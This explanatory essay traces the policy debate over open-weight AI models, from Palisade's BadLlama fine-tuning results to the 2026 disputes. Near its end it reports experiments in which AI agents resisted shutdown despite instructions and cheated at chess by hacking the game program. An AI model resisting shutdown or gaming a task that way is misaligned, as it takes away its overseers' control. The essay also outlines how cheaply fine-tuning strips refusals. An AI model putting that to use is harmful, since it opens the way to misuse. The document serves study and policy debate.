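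The commenter accepted that an attacker would probably need fine-tuning for the biological example, but claimed to have seen a pretext that a developer could hardly block without making the model much less useful. Kapoor and colleagues give a public example of the same problem. They showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a recently discovered security flaw and asked what was wrong with it, and both models identified the flaw. Programmers ask such questions every day to fix their code, so a model has no reason to refuse. Removing refusals therefore gives an attacker little extra help with this kind of work, even though Ladish thought the danger was clearest in cyberattacks.

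A closed service has defences besides refusal. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer can change, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it and for what. The developer may therefore notice a suspicious series of requests even if each one looks harmless. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that companies could do this reliably and warned against assuming that closed models are safe.

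Lermen's prediction about open models has held up well so far. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to show that better reasoning makes misuse more practical in a model that remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. His prediction about closed services is harder to confirm. Hadley's point shows that a developer can react to an attack, which is less than Lermen predicted, and companies that favour open models still argued in 2026 that outsiders could misuse closed ones or break into them. But the contrast he drew holds even without perfect security, as long as developers can keep repairing closed models after release.

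### The claimed benefits of openness

Supporters of open release also claim benefits that a ban would remove, including independent research. Kapoor and colleagues write that studies of a model's internal workings, security and safety often require the weights. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments, and their safety filters can block legitimate work, such as simulating people's online behavior, including abuse. Kapoor and colleagues list Yang and colleagues' paper on removing safety training among the research that open models made possible. Palisade's Llama 2 experiments also depended on open weights.

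Palisade never denied this benefit but thought the harm would outweigh it. Under the 70B post, another commenter worried that restricting weights would leave safety research to a few private organisations and make its methods less robust. Lermen replied that Yang and colleagues would support open release under certain conditions. Developers could filter harmful text from the training data, design safeguards that are harder to remove, or build models that break when someone tries to retrain them for harm. Lermen was not sure the last idea would work on models like Llama.

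Supporters also claim that openness improves security. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry open letter from 2026, argues that many teams can find and repair faults in an open model, whereas a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Palisade answers with Lermen's objection to the term "open source", which is that nobody can read weights as programmers read code. This objection limits the claim but does not defeat it, since Palisade found a weakness in Llama 2 by testing the model from outside.

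The third benefit is a wider spread of power. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, from the Senate meeting, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards. The Press Herald quotes his prepared claim that open source "helps level the playing field". Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, far more than most small companies can afford. A company that downloads the model avoids this expense and can run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone else, which matters in medicine and finance.

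They also argue that users of an open model can change its behaviour to suit their own purposes, whereas the maker of a closed model decides for everyone how it should behave. This benefit depends on the same fine-tuning that Palisade treated as a weakness, so no developer can remove the weakness entirely without losing the benefit.

Open models increase competition only to a limited extent. They do nothing to loosen a few companies' hold on chips and computing, and according to Stanford HAI's letter, most people who build on open models rely on a small number of them. Even so, Ladish's proposals would concentrate control much further. He told Filan that a government that shared his beliefs would make leading developers operate more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology company. He justified this by the danger of building something nobody could control, and thought even a 10% chance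 of AGI within two years warranted drastic action. Someone who expects AGI later, or who fears powerful companies and governments more than runaway AI, could accept all of Palisade's experimental results and still prefer open release.

### Uplift studies and the capability gap

Uplift studies test whether language models help people more than the internet alone does, which the BadLlama experiments did not test. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024, by Mouton and others and by Patwardhan and others. Both found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. These results supported Zuckerberg's answer for the models of the time, but they do not show whether it holds for later ones. Information also may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

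*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release does not show how much harm the model could eventually do, since people may fine-tune it later.

The gap in ability between open and closed models has meanwhile narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly catching up.

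A small gap in ability between open and closed models can support either side, depending on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If a criminal can easily trick a closed model into helping, a slightly less able open model gives him nothing new. If closed services refuse most such requests, as Lermen expected, an open model without refusals gives him help he could not otherwise get, from a model now far more capable than Llama 2. The added risk compared with a search engine very probably grows as open models improve, whatever happens to closed ones.

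Any remaining delay has some value because it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before open models can do the same work. Ladish's doubts about slow repairs apply here, since extra time does not help a device that nobody updates.

Comparing each new model with earlier open models can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to the one before, while the total risk rises far above its 2023 level. The marginal-risk test can detect this only if someone also compares new models with an older, fixed baseline.

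Palisade had supported its case with Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks, but in 2026 he no longer put misuse first. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called the use of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks his "secondary concern". His main concern was that authoritarian governments would acquire powerful AI, a danger he thought did not depend on whether the weights were open. The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of disparaging open-weight models to protect its business from cheaper competitors.

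## Llama 3 and after, 2024 to 2026: cheaper removal, new safeguards and public policy

Palisade returned to Meta's models in 2024, after Llama 3 had replaced Llama 2. In *Badllama 3*, dated 1 July, Palisade's Dmitrii Volkov reports that standard fine-tuning tools removed the refusals from the 70B model in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The 8B model took five minutes and less than 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to about 30 minutes for the 70B model and one minute for the 8B model.

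The altered models scored almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice tests of general ability. Volkov measured refusals with HarmBench, a public set of 510 harmful requests, and the altered models tried to answer about as often as models do under the most successful jailbreaks. He warned that this measure counts attempts to answer, not their quality, so a model could score highly while producing gibberish. He thought the answers looked reasonably good when he read them, but left a proper comparison with the original model to a later version of the paper.

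The $2.50 covers only computing. Volkov reused training examples that Palisade had made for its earlier papers, and he already knew the approach worked, so someone starting from nothing would have spent more.

The lower price probably matters less than the trend. Removing safety training already cost under $200 in 2023, which is unlikely to have deterred many people with a serious plan to do harm. Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and he expected a further two- to tenfold reduction in 2025. This supports Palisade's claim that the safeguards in a released model must withstand methods nobody has invented yet.

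Volkov also points out that one person can do the work and share a small file that removes the refusals from anyone else's copy. It took 20 days for somebody outside Palisade to publish a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals. So most people who want such a model don't need the skill or the $2.50 to make one themselves. The paper does not measure how much harm they could do with it, and neither did the 2023 experiments.

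### The US government's report of July 2024

Four weeks later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). It had received 332 comments in the consultation to which Kapoor's group contributed. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard and concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and to monitor the risks.

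NTIA accepted much of what Palisade had shown. *Public Safety*, its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, cites the 13B BadLlama paper for the cost of removing Llama 2's safeguards. NTIA acknowledged that people can also bypass a closed model's safeguards, but found that having the weights makes this easier. It also agreed that nobody can feasibly reverse a release.

NTIA disagreed, writing that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It called the added risk from cyberattacks unclear and thought that phishing and other ways of deceiving people might be the most significant kind in the near term. But it mentioned one case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download employees' login details.

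Under the monitoring plan, the government would collect evidence, partly through audits and research, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to models. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with a dangerous ability.

For Palisade this difficulty is decisive, because a restriction that arrives after release cannot bring the weights back. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* proposes a partial solution, which is to monitor the leading closed models, since open models are likely to have similar abilities within months or years. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the government would have some warning, but it would have to decide on a restriction and put it into force before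 open models caught up. This becomes harder as the delay between closed and open models shrinks.

Palisade's argument would require somebody to decide before each release whether the model was too dangerous. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked for roughly this in the consultation, recommending that the weights of high-risk models be prevented from becoming widely available. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* considers several ways to do so, including prohibitions, licences and staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while watching for harm. It warns that restrictions could slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. That last objection became much stronger once Chinese companies were publishing some of the best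 open models.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to the rule that Palisade's argument implies. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing more than $100 million to train. One of the bill's sponsors said no such model was publicly available yet.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the amended bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a copy fine-tuned by someone else, could "cause or enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer would therefore have had to consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. An earlier draft was more explicit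 and counted a dangerous ability even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it, which is close to a description of BadLlama.

The bill also contained a version of the marginal-risk test. The earlier draft counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The committee thought this exclusion was too broad, because it might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree if the maker could have used a knife instead. It replaced the wording with a narrower exception, which covered only harms caused by information that was already publicly accessible. The exception would have written Zuckerberg's answer to Harris into law, but only for information. The committee called the new wording imperfect, partly because the public information might itself have come from another AI system.

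Developers of open models were particularly worried about the requirement that they be able to shut a model down, since they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also describes a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which Wiener presented as a response to concerns from the open-source community. But the main obstacle for open developers, the release rule, remained. If fine-tuning can undo any refusal training, a developer can satisfy such a rule only by showing that the model is not dangerous without that training. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that the bill was overkill unless large models posed existential risks, given how useful open weights are to startups and academic researchers.

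Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and relies mainly on disclosure. In a California Senate press release, the Berkeley researcher Jessica Newman said SB 53 would "produce public information that helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". Disclosure is closer to NTIA's monitoring than to a rule on releasing weights.

Neither the Assembly analysis nor an earlier California Senate analysis lists Palisade among the bill's supporters, though both list MATS, the fellowship programme where the Llama 2 work began. This does not show that Palisade opposed the bill, and organisations could add their names later.

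### Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

Developers had meanwhile begun to act on the more modest request in Palisade's papers, to evaluate what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing it. The best-known case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested the larger model as an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing requests, and then to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking.

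Gade and colleagues raised the possibility of this second kind of training in 2023 but did not test it. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tasks, and the researchers judged that releasing it would not substantially advance what open models could do.

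Thinking Machines, a US AI company, took a similar approach to its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst abilities. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

These tests are almost exactly the evaluation Palisade asked for, and they are a much better basis for a decision than refusal rates. But a company can only try the attacks it knows about and can afford, while the weights will remain available to people with better methods. Both companies also judged their models partly against other open models, which can let the total risk rise a little with each release. Thinking Machines writes that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient".

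No one is required to run such tests, either. Hadley observes that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results. He wants models tested before open release to see how well their safeguards resist removal. The need for this testing grows with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous capability in larger models than in smaller ones.

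### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Testing can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it does not make the model safer. Refusal training fails because the knowledge is still in the weights, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. NTIA had said that weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release might work, but noted how little anyone knew about how well different safeguards worked.

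*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. The researchers removed text about dangerous biological topics from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those topics and left their performance on unrelated ones about the same. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text on the dangerous topics, and the models resisted this far better than models with other safeguards.

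Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the most direct technical answer to BadLlama. Palisade only had to remove the model's tendency to refuse, but an attacker facing a filtered model has to find the missing knowledge and teach it, which takes expertise and a large collection of suitable text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may find some of what it never learned. The models were also small by the standards of 2025.

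Filtering training data probably offers less protection against hacking, because the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Lermen and colleagues had pointed out this limit. A model that can repair software can usually also find ways to break it. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous is easier to separate from the rest of biology, although that boundary is not sharp either. Thinking Machines calls removing dangerous abilities through the choice of training data "an active research question rather than an established solution".

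### Meta after Llama 3

Meta, whose releases had started the argument, at first went on to release more powerful models. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Understanding AI described this version as by far the most powerful open-weight model yet, though a little behind the best closed ones. Zuckerberg published an accompanying letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

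A year later he was more cautious. In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed model. He gave safety as the reason, but money probably mattered as well. In 2024 he had explained that Meta could release its models openly because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Meta has since spent enormous sums on AI and needs to recover that money.

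Meta still supports open weights in general and signed the 2026 industry letter defending them. But Zuckerberg now accepts that some models may be too dangerous to publish, which is the principle behind Palisade's case. Like Palisade in 2023, he did not say how dangerous a model must be before its weights should be withheld.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 the most contested releases came from China. One of them, Kimi K3, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some officials reportedly wanted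 to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) described the two leading American laboratories as opposed to researchers and startups that favoured open release. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

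The industry letter quoted in the previous section appeared two days later. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August and noted that OpenAI had joined. Few of the signatories are disinterested, since many sell chips or computing, or build products on open models.

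The two sides no longer disagreed much about what the BadLlama experiments had shown. NVIDIA and the other signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they dispute Palisade's conclusion. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and prepare for attacks, and that premature restrictions would push innovation overseas.

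In his reply for Anthropic, published on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a good argument whatever Anthropic's motives. Such a ban would not meet Palisade's concern either, because the weights would still be on the internet for everybody else.

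He also rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Software is less one-sided because defenders can use the same model to find and repair faults, but the risks there had also grown since 2023. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview was not an open model, but Palisade's forecast that later models would be far more dangerous than Llama 2 had come true for hacking.

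Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing before release for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He thought testing should determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. This would legally require the evaluation Palisade requested, but only if the tests included models with their safeguards removed, which his statement does not specify. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because it has the same interest in preventing them. Without that cooperation, an American rule would not control the release of future Kimi models.

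Thinking Machines made its own proposal on 31 July. A developer would first offer a powerful model through a monitored service, then perhaps let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers or give vetted defenders special access. At each step the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it would publish the weights only when that standard allowed it. A model too risky to publish at first might become safe enough once defenders had prepared.

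Of the proposals made that summer, this one fits Palisade's argument best. A developer can withdraw access at every stage before the last, so mistakes can be corrected for longer. Defenders also get the early access that the industry letter asks for. But the developer still decides for itself when the evidence is good enough. Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly, so that what defenders learn is not out of date, and competition would add to the pressure for speed.

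### Palisade's position since 2024

Palisade itself has shifted its focus from model weights to AI agents. Its account of its work in 2025 features experiments in which some agents resisted being shut down, even when instructed to allow it, and sometimes cheated at chess by hacking the program they were playing in. Palisade describes its aim as reducing "civilization-scale risks from agentic AI systems" and has built relationships with policymakers in Washington.

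Palisade's later experiments with models that act on their own pursue a concern that Ladish raised when discussing BadLlama in 2024. He told Filan that its immediate implications were about misuse, but that he also saw a lesson about controlling AI. If a little fine-tuning could remove a model's safety training, he argued, the training had not gone very deep, and he did not expect fine-tuning to be enough to make an AGI safe.

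Ladish also thought that keeping weights closed would not be enough. In the same interview, he estimated that the leading AI companies could protect their weights from most opportunistic thieves but not from the most capable governments, and called the situation "pretty dire". He worried even more about theft of the training source code, because it would let a less cautious group build something more powerful.

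None of this is a retraction of the 2023 case against releasing powerful models. Palisade's newer work adds another reason not to release them, since a model that resisted being shut down would be much harder to stop if thousands of people were running their own copies.
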